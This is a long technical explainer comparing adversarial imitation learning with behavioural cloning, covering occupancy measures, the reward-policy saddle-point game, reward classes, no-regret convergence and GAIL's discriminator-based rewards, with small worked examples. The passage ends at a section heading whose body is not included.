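# Adversarial imitation learning as a game between reward and policy, compared with behavioural cloning

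## Imitation learning, behavioural cloning and the adversarial alternative

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from recordings of an expert doing the task. People use it when a behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score. For example, good driving is hard to write down as a formula, as Sun and van der Schaar observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, learned from human driving instead. Robots that handle objects and language models that answer questions now learn partly in the same way.

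There are two main ways to use the recordings. Behavioural cloning (BC) uses supervised learning, which means learning a rule from examples of inputs and correct outputs, to predict the expert's action in each state. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) sets up a game. One side looks for a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, under which the expert does better than the learner, and the other side changes the learner to remove the difference. BC needs only the recordings, while AIL also has to let the learner act in the environment or a simulator of it, often for many episodes. The usual argument for AIL is that it can work with fewer demonstrations.

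### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. An episode has steps h = 1, …, H, where H is called the horizon. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a), which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The first state comes from a fixed distribution ρ. A reward function r assigns a number r_h(s, a), usually between 0 and 1, to each state-action pair at each step. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) of choosing action a in state s at step h. A trajectory τ is the record of one episode, s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H.

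The model applies to very different systems. For a robot arm, the state might be joint angles and a camera image, and physics determines the transition probabilities. For a language model, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text, so the dynamics are known and involve no chance.

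Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two good states, here called X and Y, one bad state, and a horizon of 2. Each episode starts in X or Y with equal probability. In a good state, the expert always takes the right action, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to X or Y with equal probability. The wrong action earns nothing and leads to the bad state, where the agent stays and earns nothing whatever it does. The example is a simplified model of a walking robot that falls over, or a video game that ends at the first serious mistake.

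### Value and occupancy

The value of a policy π under a reward function r, written V_r(π), is the average total reward that π collects per episode. In the toy case, the expert receives a reward of 1 at each of two steps, so its value is 2.

There is a second way to write the value, and most of the theory of AIL rests on it. Let the occupancy measure d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The agent collects r_h(s, a) at that step with exactly this probability. Summing over all pairs and all steps gives

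V_r(π) = Σ_h Σ_(s,a) d_h^π(s, a) · r_h(s, a).

So value is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy. The policy and the environment affect it only through d, and the goal affects it only through r. A learner that does not know r can still compare its occupancy measure with the expert's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies, so policies with close occupancies have close values whatever the reward.

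Occupancies at one step depend on those at the step before. The agent can only reach s′ from somewhere, so

d_(h+1)^π(s′, a′) = π_(h+1)(a′ | s′) · Σ_(s,a) P_h(s′ | s, a) · d_h^π(s, a).

An early choice of action therefore affects later occupancies through the transition probabilities P, so the policy alone is not enough to work out d^π. That also requires either knowledge of P or trial runs.

Dividing d_h^π(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s at that step recovers the policy π_h(a | s), at least in states the policy reaches. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on this one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures, in a setting where episodes never end and later rewards are discounted. A learner can therefore imitate an expert by copying either the expert's policy or its occupancy measure.

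### The imitation problem

The learner receives N trajectories, each from a separate episode in which the expert follows its policy π^E. The trajectories contain states and actions but no rewards. In the strict form of the problem that Ho and Ermon study, the learner also cannot request more data from the expert during training and receives no reward signal from any other source.

The measure of success is the imitation gap, V_r(π^E) − V_r(π), where r is the true reward. The learner has no access to this number, but experimenters can usually compute it because they chose a task whose reward they know. The gap compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy, so a learner that faithfully copies a mediocre expert has a gap of zero, and one that does better than the expert has a negative gap.

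Papers make different assumptions about the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows any expert policy, good or bad. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an expert that favours better actions under the true reward but chooses with some randomness. The toy case has a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state.

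### Behavioural cloning as maximum likelihood

BC picks the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory τ is a product in which the environment and the policy take turns:

Pr(τ) = ρ(s₁) · π₁(a₁ | s₁) · P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π₂(a₂ | s₂) · … · π_H(a_H | s_H).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log Pr(τ) = Σ_h log π_h(a_h | s_h) + (terms in ρ and P).

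The terms in brackets do not contain π, so they add the same constant to every candidate policy's score and do not affect which policy scores highest. BC therefore only has to maximise the sum of log π_h(a_h | s_h) over all steps of all N trajectories. The recordings already contain every state and action in that sum, so BC needs neither a simulator nor any knowledge of the transition probabilities.

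When there are few enough states to list in a table, the maximisation splits into a separate small problem for each state at each step, and the answer is to count:

π_h^BC(a | s) = (trajectories with state s and action a at step h) ÷ (trajectories with state s at step h).

If the expert braked in three of four recorded visits to some state, the clone brakes there with probability 3/4. If no trajectory passes through s at step h, the likelihood does not depend on what the policy does there, so any rule there maximises it. The convention is to give each action the same probability.

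Suppose the learner in the toy case has two demonstrations, one that goes from X to X and one from X to Y. BC learns the right action in X at step 1 and in both good states at step 2. It has no example of Y at step 1, so it guesses there. Half of all episodes start in Y and half of those guesses are wrong, so a quarter of episodes go wrong at step 1. Each loses the full reward of 2, so the imitation gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

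Practical problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network usually takes its place. The network can produce an answer even in states absent from the data by generalising from similar ones. The search then runs over a policy class, the set of policies that the network can represent. Theorists call the problem well-specified, or realizable, when this class contains the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues make that their main assumption. They also point out that much of the older theory scored BC by counting wrong actions, whereas practitioners commonly minimise the logarithmic loss, the negative of the log-likelihood above. Language-model developers minimise this loss on a large scale in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict the next token of good sample answers. Sun and van der Schaar explain that this is BC under another name.

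### Distribution shift

BC learns how to act in the states that the expert visited. When the learner acts on its own, a mistake can take it to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Distribution shift, or covariate shift, is this difference between the distribution of states in the training data and the distribution that the learner meets in use.

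A competent driver, for example, stays near the middle of the lane, so hours of recordings may contain hardly any examples of steering back from the verge. A policy cloned from these recordings soon needs those examples if it drifts a little to one side.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trace the trouble with behavioural cloning to supervised learning's usual assumption that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Driving violates this assumption because steering changes what the driver sees next. In the worst case, the learner's accumulated error grows with the square of the horizon, although Foster and colleagues find that this worst case applies more narrowly than people had thought.

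More demonstrations make the first mistake rarer, which is often enough, but they contain little information about how to recover from it. In the toy case, Y at step 1 is missing from the demonstrations by chance, and a few more would probably include it. The trap is missing because the expert never goes there, so no number of demonstrations from this expert would include it. An example from the trap would not help in the toy case, where no action makes a difference, but on a road the learner would gain a lot from an example of a state the expert avoids.

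### The adversarial idea

AIL targets the imitation gap directly. Because the true reward is unknown, it solves a min-max problem over a class of candidate rewards. It finds the reward under which the expert's value exceeds the learner's by the most, improves the policy under that reward, and repeats until the largest difference is small. If the true reward belongs to the class, the true imitation gap is at most this remaining difference, apart from the error due to observing only N expert trajectories. Since value is occupancy-weighted reward, removing the difference for every reward in a rich enough class amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure.

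BC copies the conditional distribution of the expert's actions given the state, while AIL copies the joint distribution, or how often the expert is in each state and takes each action there. With unlimited demonstrations, both methods lead to the expert's policy, as Xu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, but with few demonstrations they can produce different policies.

In the toy case, with the same two demonstrations, we look for the policy whose occupancies are closest to those in the data, measured by the sum of absolute differences. This policy takes the right action wherever the demonstrations show it, so we only need to work out what it does in Y at step 1. Let β be the probability of the right action there.

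- At step 1 the mismatch is 1 whatever β is. The demonstrations never start in Y and the learner often does, and no choice of action can change that.
- At step 2 the demonstrations are in X half the time, in Y half the time and never in the trap. The learner is in the trap with probability (1 − β)/2, and the mismatch comes to 1 − β.

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. The learner takes the right action in a state where it had no example at that step, because the wrong action would later lead it to a state the expert never visits. The imitation gap falls from 0.5 to 0.

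In this favourable example, the calculation uses the true transition probabilities and works because a wrong action visibly affects the next state. Xu and colleagues also construct problems in which actions have no effect on the next state, so the second step gives no information about which action to take in the first.

AIL is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, and some authors treat the two as one subject. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) does so, and notes that searching over rewards instead of policies also lets the designer build in prior knowledge about the task, for instance that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. When the aim is imitation, though, the reward matters only as a means of finding a good policy.

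### Two kinds of cost

In most applications nobody knows the transition probabilities, so the learner has to run its policy to find out its own occupancies, and it has to do so again each time the policy changes. Imitation learning can therefore require two kinds of data, N expert trajectories and K episodes that the learner itself runs in the environment. For BC, K is zero. The sample complexity of a method is the number of demonstrations, or of episodes, that suffices to bring the imitation gap below a target ε, so a claim that a method is "sample-efficient" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two it refers to.

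GAIL, the best-known AIL algorithm, generally needed little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment, as Ho and Ermon acknowledged when they introduced it. It used about as many environment samples as an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm had needed to train the experts from the true reward. Ten years later, Xu and colleagues (2026) still treat heavy interaction as a significant limitation of AIL.

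The trade-off between N and K depends on the setting. On a physical robot, each attempt takes time and energy, wears the equipment, and often requires a person to supervise or reset the scene, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe in *Physical AI* (2026). A failed attempt may also break something. In a simulator, or for a language model that only has to append tokens, an episode takes computing time. Demonstrations vary just as much in how hard they are to collect. A day of driving produces many as a by-product, while Sun and van der Schaar consider it prohibitively expensive to have users write ideal chatbot answers at scale.

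Methods such as DAgger belong to a third setting, which requires expert time during training because the expert must say what to do in states the learner has reached. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) revisits it for language-model agents. Foster and colleagues use "online" for methods that query the expert in this way, whereas the 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues uses it for AIL only because the learner acts in the environment.

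## The saddle-point problem: a reward player against a policy player

Written as a formula, the problem that AIL solves is

min_π max_(r ∈ R) [ V_r(π^E) − V_r(π) ],

where R is the reward class, the set of candidate rewards. Researchers describe the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation as players in a game, a reward player and a policy player, though each is just an optimisation routine.

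Because value is occupancy-weighted reward, the quantity in brackets equals

Σ_h Σ_(s,a) r_h(s, a) · [d_h^E(s, a) − d_h^π(s, a)],

where d^E is the expert's occupancy measure. The reward player's best move is to put high rewards on state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner, and low rewards on pairs that the learner visits more often, as far as R allows. The policy player has no influence on V_r(π^E), so its best move is to make V_r(π) as large as possible. That is ordinary reinforcement learning, with r as the reward.

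The policy player's reinforcement learning usually takes more computation than the reward player's half of the game. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions per state and 20 steps, the tree has over a million paths, and the policy player may have to search all of them. Behavioural cloning only has to choose between two actions at each of the 20 states on the expert's path.

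The smallest useful example has one state, two actions and one step. The expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7, the learner takes it with probability p, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the actions earn r₁ and r₂, the expert's lead is

V_r(π^E) − V_r(π) = (0.7 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

The worst reward for the learner is r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0 when p is below 0.7, and r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1 when p is above 0.7. The largest gap is |0.7 − p|, which is zero only when p = 0.7.

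### From the largest gap to the true gap

If R contains the true reward, the true imitation gap is one of the gaps being maximised over, so the largest gap bounds it. A learner at p = 0.65 is within 0.05 of the expert whichever action is rewarded, so nobody has to find out which one is. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that the guarantee also covers every other task whose reward is in R.

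Theoretical papers often assume that R contains the true reward; *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) is one example. How reasonable this assumption is depends on where R comes from. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) considers people who can list what matters in driving, such as collisions, following distance and choice of lane, but cannot say how much weight each deserves. Its reward class R contains every weighting of such a list, within a limit on the size of the weights, so it contains the true reward only if the list is complete.

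Suppose the true reward r* lies outside R, but some r′ in R differs from it by at most ε_R at every state-action pair and step. Swapping r* for r′ changes the value of any policy by at most H·ε_R. This applies once to the expert and once to the learner, so

true imitation gap ≤ largest gap over R + 2H·ε_R.

Abbeel and Ng state a bound of this kind for episodes that never end, so a slightly wrong class does limited damage, though a badly wrong one can make the game useless. Suppose that in the one-state example R contains only rewards that depend on the state. Every reward in R then gives both actions the same value, so the largest gap is zero for every p. This includes a learner that never takes action 1, which earns 0.7 less than the expert if action 1 is the one whose true reward is 1.

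It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) trained simulated robots from ten expert trajectories, once with rewards linear in the state features and once with rewards from a neural network. The linear version did almost as well. Shani and colleagues suggest that a reward class may be good enough without containing the true reward, provided it can still lead to a good policy. But these were standard benchmark tasks, and the result is weak evidence about tasks where an important feature is missing.

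### Convex in occupancies but not in policies

The objective is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the reward when the occupancy measure is fixed and linear in the occupancy measure when the reward is fixed. The game has a well-behaved solution if both players also choose from convex sets, which contain the average of any two of their members.

The set of occupancy measures is convex. A table of non-negative numbers d_h(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies two linear conditions:

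- At step 1, the entries for each state add up to its starting probability: Σ_a d_1(s, a) = ρ(s).
- At each later step, the entries for a state add up to the probability of arriving there: Σ_(a′) d_(h+1)(s′, a′) = Σ_(s,a) P_h(s′ | s, a) · d_h(s, a).

If two tables satisfy the same linear conditions, so does their average. Abbeel and Ng describe producing the average by flipping a coin at the start of each episode to choose which of two policies to follow until the end. This mixed policy's value under any reward is the average of the two policies' values.

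If the reward class is convex, closed and bounded, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point, a pair of reward and occupancy measure from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The order of play is also irrelevant, because min max and max min are equal. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that either some single reward separates the expert from everything the learner can do, or there is some mixture of the learner's policies that no reward in the class distinguishes from the expert. If the learner can copy the expert exactly, the first case is impossible. The value of the game is then at most zero, and exactly zero if R contains a constant reward, under which all policies tie.

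Convexity fails if we average policies state by state instead. Suppose a driver must avoid turning left at two junctions in a row, and the reward is 1 for avoiding this and 0 otherwise. One policy always turns left at the first junction and never at the second, and another does the reverse. Neither policy ever fails, so choosing between them by a coin flip at the start never fails either. But a policy that averages their action probabilities turns left half the time at each junction and fails in a quarter of episodes. The probability of two left turns is the product of the probabilities of turning left at each junction, and a product xy is not a convex function of x and y. Xu and colleagues (2022) prove that the objective built on the sum of absolute differences, which the previous section used for the toy case, can be non-convex in the policy for this reason.

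In small problems with known transition probabilities, this is easy to avoid because a linear program can search over occupancy measures directly, and its solution converts back into an ordinary policy. Neural networks represent the policy rather than the occupancy measure, so this guarantee is lost. Theoretical analyses can recover it by allowing mixtures of networks, but it does not extend to a single trained network.

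### What each reward class measures

The choice of R determines what "close to the expert" means. Swamy and colleagues use a term from statistics, integral probability metric, for a distance of this form, which is the largest difference in average score over a class of functions. The four classes below are the standard examples. In the first two, φ is a list of k features and w is a list of weights.

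| Reward class R | What the largest gap measures |
|---|---|
| r = w · φ, with the squares of the weights summing to at most 1 | Straight-line distance between the expert's and the learner's feature totals |
| r = w · φ, with non-negative weights summing to 1 | The learner's largest shortfall on any one feature |
| All rewards between 0 and 1 | Total variation distance between occupancies, added up over steps |
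| All rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein distance between occupancies, added up over steps |

**Linear rewards in a ball.** Abbeel and Ng use the class in the first row, the unit ball of the ℓ2 norm. Let μ(π) be the vector of average feature totals over an episode. The value of π is then w · μ(π), and the gap is w · (μ(π^E) − μ(π)), which is largest when w points along the difference. The learner only has to match the k entries of μ(π^E). One of their tests used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, each marking a block of 16 by 16 cells. The learner could take any route within a block, as long as its average time there matched the expert's.

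*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) replaced Abbeel and Ng's ball of reward weights with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This assumes that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. The resulting measure is the learner's largest shortfall from the expert on any feature. Suppose the expert's totals on two features are 8 and 5, and the learner's are 9 and 9. The straight-line distance between them is about 4.1, so Abbeel and Ng's criterion would push the learner back towards the expert. The largest shortfall is −1, meaning that the learner beats the expert by at least 1 under every reward in the class. Syed and Schapire prove that the learned policy can therefore be better than the expert's, but the improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs. The method can also run without an expert if the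 expert's totals are set to zero, in which case it produces the policy with the best worst-case reward.

**All bounded rewards.** Here the reward player can set every entry separately. It chooses 1 wherever the expert's occupancy is higher and 0 everywhere else, so the largest gap is

½ Σ_h Σ_(s,a) |d_h^E(s, a) − d_h^π(s, a)|.

This is the total variation distance at each step, added up over the episode. It is half the bound in the previous section because the places where the expert's occupancy is higher account for half the total difference. Bounded rewards are the safest choice in one respect, since the class contains any true reward between 0 and 1. But the class also treats neighbouring states as unrelated. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so finite sets of demonstrations and trial runs share no states. The distance between the two samples is then at its maximum however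 well the robot moves.

A Lipschitz reward cannot change faster than a set rate as the state and action change. The largest gap between expert and learner under such rewards is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the expert always drives at 50 km/h, learners that always drive at 51 and 90 are equally far from it in total variation, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 40. Using the Wasserstein distance requires choosing a sensible measure of distance between states. In Shani and colleagues' experiment on a simulated running robot, penalising steep rewards made training more stable for both their own method and GAIL, whose classifier corresponds to another distance.

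A larger reward class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also gives the reward player more ways to exploit sampling errors in a small set of demonstrations. In the one-state example, if the expert chose action 1 in six of ten demonstrations, the apparent target would be 0.6. With thousands of states there are thousands of such errors, and a reward player that can choose any bounded reward can exploit all of them.

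### Why alternating best responses do not settle

An obvious algorithm lets the players take turns, each making its best move against the other's latest one. In the one-state example, suppose the learner starts at p = 1. The expert takes action 2 more often than the learner, so the reward becomes r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. The learner's best reply is p = 0. Now the expert takes action 1 more often than the learner, the reward reverses, and the learner goes back to p = 1.

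This continues forever. The individual policies have largest gaps of 0.3 and 0.7, and the average of p over the rounds tends to 0.5, where the gap is still 0.2. More rounds do not help because each reward is chosen in response to the latest policy alone.

Now let the reward answer the running average of all past policies. While that average is below 0.7 the reward favours action 1, and while it is above 0.7 it favours action 2. Starting from p = 1, the learner plays

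1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1,

which averages exactly 0.7 after ten rounds. From then on the average stays within 0.7/K of the target after K rounds. The learner still jumps between the extremes, and only the mixture of its past policies imitates the expert.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms also use past policies. In their max-margin version, each round uses the reward under which the expert beats every previous policy by the widest margin, and the learner then solves the reinforcement-learning problem for that reward. A simpler projection version compares the expert with a weighted mixture of past policies and adjusts the weights each round. On the one-state example, with the two actions as features, it would finish after two policies, with weight 0.7 on "always action 1" and 0.3 on "always action 2".

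### The no-regret scheme

A general way to reach the saddle point uses regret, a measure from online learning. A player's regret after K rounds is what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned, minus what the player earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by K tends to zero whatever the opponent does.

Let the players produce policies π₁, …, π_K and rewards r₁, …, r_K, and let π̄ be the mixed policy that picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode. Write L(π, r) for the expert's lead V_r(π^E) − V_r(π), and L̂(π, r) for the same quantity with the expert's value estimated from the N demonstrations. Let e_N be the largest error in that estimate over all rewards in R. Then for any r in R:

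1. The value of π̄ is an average, so K · L(π̄, r) = Σ_k L(π_k, r).
2. Using the estimate costs at most e_N a round, so this sum is at most Σ_k L̂(π_k, r) + K·e_N.
3. No fixed reward beats the rewards actually played by more than the reward player's regret, so Σ_k L̂(π_k, r) ≤ Σ_k L̂(π_k, r_k) + Reg_reward.
4. Returning from the estimate to the expert's true value costs another K·e_N at most, which leaves Σ_k L(π_k, r_k) to bound.
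5. That sum is the amount by which the expert outscored the learner during training. The expert's policy is one fixed choice that the policy player could have made, so the sum is at most Reg_policy.

Putting these together and dividing by K gives

max_(r ∈ R) L(π̄, r) ≤ (Reg_policy + Reg_reward)/K + 2e_N.

Shani and colleagues use this inequality to analyse their method, and *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) starts from the same split between policy and reward updates. The split lets the designer choose each player's algorithm separately. More rounds reduce only the regret terms, while e_N depends on the demonstrations. If action 1 appears in six of ten demonstrations, e_N is 0.1, and a learner that solves the estimated game perfectly stops at p = 0.6, a distance of 0.1 from the expert.

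Simple alternation fails this test. The learner has no regret, because it always has the best reply to the current reward, but the reward player's average regret settles at 0.7. The inequality is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Under the running-average rule, the learner always replies after seeing the reward, so the reward player's average regret tends to about 0.42, yet the mixture converges.

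Only one player needs to be cautious if the other then makes its best reply, because a best reply to the opponent's current move never produces positive regret. Syed and Schapire make the reward player cautious. After every round, they multiply each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better the learner did on that feature, which shifts weight towards the features on which it did worse. For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds needed grows only as log k for k features, whereas the known bound for Abbeel and Ng's method grows as k log k. Both methods, though, have to solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem in every round.

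In Shani and colleagues' method, each player takes a small step every round instead of solving its problem completely. The policy becomes slightly more likely to take actions that look good under the current reward, and the reward rises slightly where the expert's estimated occupancy is above the learner's. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of K, so halving its contribution to the gap takes four times as many episodes. Zhou and colleagues add penalties on both the policy and the reward, which makes the optimisation error shrink faster, roughly as 1/K. However, their result is for the gap in the penalised game, not the imitation gap.

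All of these guarantees are for the mixture π̄, which is awkward to use if each policy is a large neural network. Syed and Schapire observe that at least one policy in the mixture must do as well as the guarantee, but the learner can't tell which one because it never sees the true reward. In the one-state example, either "always action 1" or "always action 2" beats the expert, depending on which action is rewarded. Abbeel and Ng suggest asking the designer to inspect the candidates and choose.

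### Why the final reward need not be the true one

At a saddle point where the learner matches the expert, the learner cannot improve on its policy under the final reward, so the expert's policy is optimal for that reward. In the one-state example, the expert mixes two actions, which is optimal only if both have the same reward, so r₁ = r₂ at the saddle point. If the true reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, the saddle-point reward does not reflect this difference. The true reward cannot appear at the saddle point because the expert's expected reward under it is 0.7, while the best policy's is 1.

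This does not weaken the guarantee, which depends on the learner's behaviour under every reward in R rather than on the final reward. But training a new policy from scratch on that final reward may fail, because every policy is optimal when r₁ = r₂.

Even for an expert who is optimal, many rewards fit equally well. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, use a standard construction called reward shaping. Choose any function Φ_h(s) of the state at each step, with Φ_(H+1) = 0, and define

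r̃_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) − Φ_h(s) + (average of Φ_(h+1)(s′) over next states s′).

The added terms cancel over an episode, except for Φ_1 at the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, which leaves the difference between any two values unchanged, so comparing the expert's value with the learner's cannot distinguish r from r̃.

Entropy regularisation narrows the possibilities. It gives the learner a bonus for random action choice, equal to a coefficient β times the entropy of its action probabilities, and this makes the best policy for each reward unique. Swamy and colleagues recommend it partly because the policy player then settles on a single policy instead of jumping between extremes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the remaining search over rewards is convex. In the one-state example the learner's best reply becomes

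p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/β)).

With β = 1, p equals 0.7 when r₁ − r₂ is about 0.85, so the difference between the two rewards is now determined, although their overall level remains free. If the expert chooses actions by this formula, 0.85 is also the true difference. A larger bonus can prevent the learner from matching the expert. With β = 2, the difference would have to be about 1.7, but rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so the learner only reaches p ≈ 0.62.

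## GAIL and the algorithms that followed it

The reward classes in the previous section set a hard limit on what the reward player can choose. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method of Ho and Ermon, allows any positive reward but subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the reward. The policy player also gets an entropy bonus. The problem is then

min_π max_(r > 0) { Σ_(s,a) r(s, a) · [d^E(s, a) − d^π(s, a)] − ψ(r) } − λ · Ent(π),

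where ψ(r) is the penalty, Ent(π) is the average entropy of the policy's action probabilities, and λ sets the size of the bonus. GAIL's rewards normally ignore the step number, so in this section d(s, a) means the share of all its steps that an agent spends on the pair (s, a), and these shares add up to 1.

Without a penalty, the reward player could multiply any difference in occupancy by an arbitrarily large reward, so the learner would have to match the expert's occupancies exactly. Ho and Ermon point out that this is impractical in large environments. A few demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs, and a learner that matched them exactly could never visit the rest.

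GAIL's penalty is the average of r − log(1 − e^(−r)) over the expert's pairs. It grows without limit as r approaches zero, so the reward player has to give the expert's pairs a positive reward. When r is large, the penalty is almost equal to r, so raising the reward further brings almost no benefit.

### From a penalty to a classifier

When we subtract the penalty from the objective, the terms d^E · r cancel and leave

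Σ [ d^E · log(1 − e^(−r)) − d^π · r ].

Now write D for 1 − e^(−r), which always lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the sum becomes

Σ [ d^E · log D + d^π · log(1 − D) ].

This is the standard training objective for a binary classifier, so choosing the worst reward for the learner amounts to training a classifier, called the discriminator. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the expert rather than the learner, if each contributes equally many pairs. Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, so D and 1 − D swap places in their formulas.

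The best D for each pair is easy to find. The derivative of the expression in brackets is d^E/D − d^π/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

D* = d^E / (d^E + d^π).

If the expert spends 0.3 of its steps on a pair and the learner spends 0.1, then D* = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Putting D* back into the sum shows what the learner is minimising. Let m be the average of d^E and d^π, and let KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from q. The sum equals

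KL(d^E ‖ m) + KL(d^π ‖ m) − 2 log 2.

The two KL terms sum to the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it (other authors halve it). It is zero when the occupancies are identical and 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 when they do not overlap.

This divergence also limits the imitation gap. The divergence is at least the square of the total variation distance, so if the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the step, the gap is at most H times the square root of the divergence. In the one-state example, where the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7, a learner that takes it with probability 0.5 has a divergence of 0.042. This gives a bound of about 0.205, slightly above the largest possible gap of 0.2.

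GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a classifier learns to distinguish them from real ones. The image network can improve by following the gradient of the classifier's output directly, but a policy cannot, because the states it visits also depend on the environment's unknown transitions. GAIL therefore turns the classifier's output into a reward and trains the policy with reinforcement learning.

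### The training loop

GAIL starts with a policy network and a discriminator network, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises log D on the expert's pairs and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D).
4. For each recorded action, add up the rewards that followed it. Change the policy so that actions followed by high totals become more likely and those followed by low totals less likely.

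Step 4 is a policy-gradient step. Its gradient estimates are noisy, so Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one round. The entropy bonus was less important in practice, and they set its weight λ to zero on every task except one, in which a simple arm reaches for a target.

Neither network is fully optimised before the other is updated, so D only approximates D*. The convergence guarantees in the previous section do not cover this procedure, and users normally keep the last policy rather than a mixture of policies.

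For most of the simulated walking and running tasks, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 pairs per round for 500 rounds, or 25 million in total. Their smallest sets of demonstrations for these tasks contained four trajectories of about 50 pairs each.

### How the sign of the reward changes behaviour

Later implementations compute the reward from D in different ways, and the table gives three common versions. The first row uses the pair from the example above. The other rows show a pair that both agents visit equally often and a pair with the example's shares reversed.

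| d^E and d^π | D* | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.39 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.39 | −1.10 |

All three rank the pairs in the same order, but the choice between them can matter when episodes vary in length. Many tasks end early, for example when a robot falls over or reaches its target. Most implementations record no reward after that, which amounts to a reward of zero for every remaining step.

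The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so ending an episode means giving up possible further reward. This helps when a robot has to stay upright, but it is a problem when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate this with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the move back. The expert's route earns 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, but the detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48, so the reward encourages the learner to keep looping between states 1 and 2.

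The reward log D has the opposite problem. A walking robot that imitates the expert perfectly has D = 0.5 and still receives a reward of −0.69 at every step. If the discriminator is almost certain that a fall did not come from the expert and sets D = 0.01, the robot receives −4.6 for falling and the episode ends. Staying up for seven more steps would give it a total of −4.9, so it scores higher by falling.

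The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but this does not remove the bias. Early in training, the learner performs poorly and the discriminator can easily distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Most rewards are therefore negative, and the learner may again do better by ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper without any demonstrations. They fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5 everywhere, so the reward −log(1 − D) was a constant 0.69. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's apparent success at imitation on such tasks may therefore come from a reward for staying upright.

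### Discriminator-Actor-Critic: ended episodes and old data

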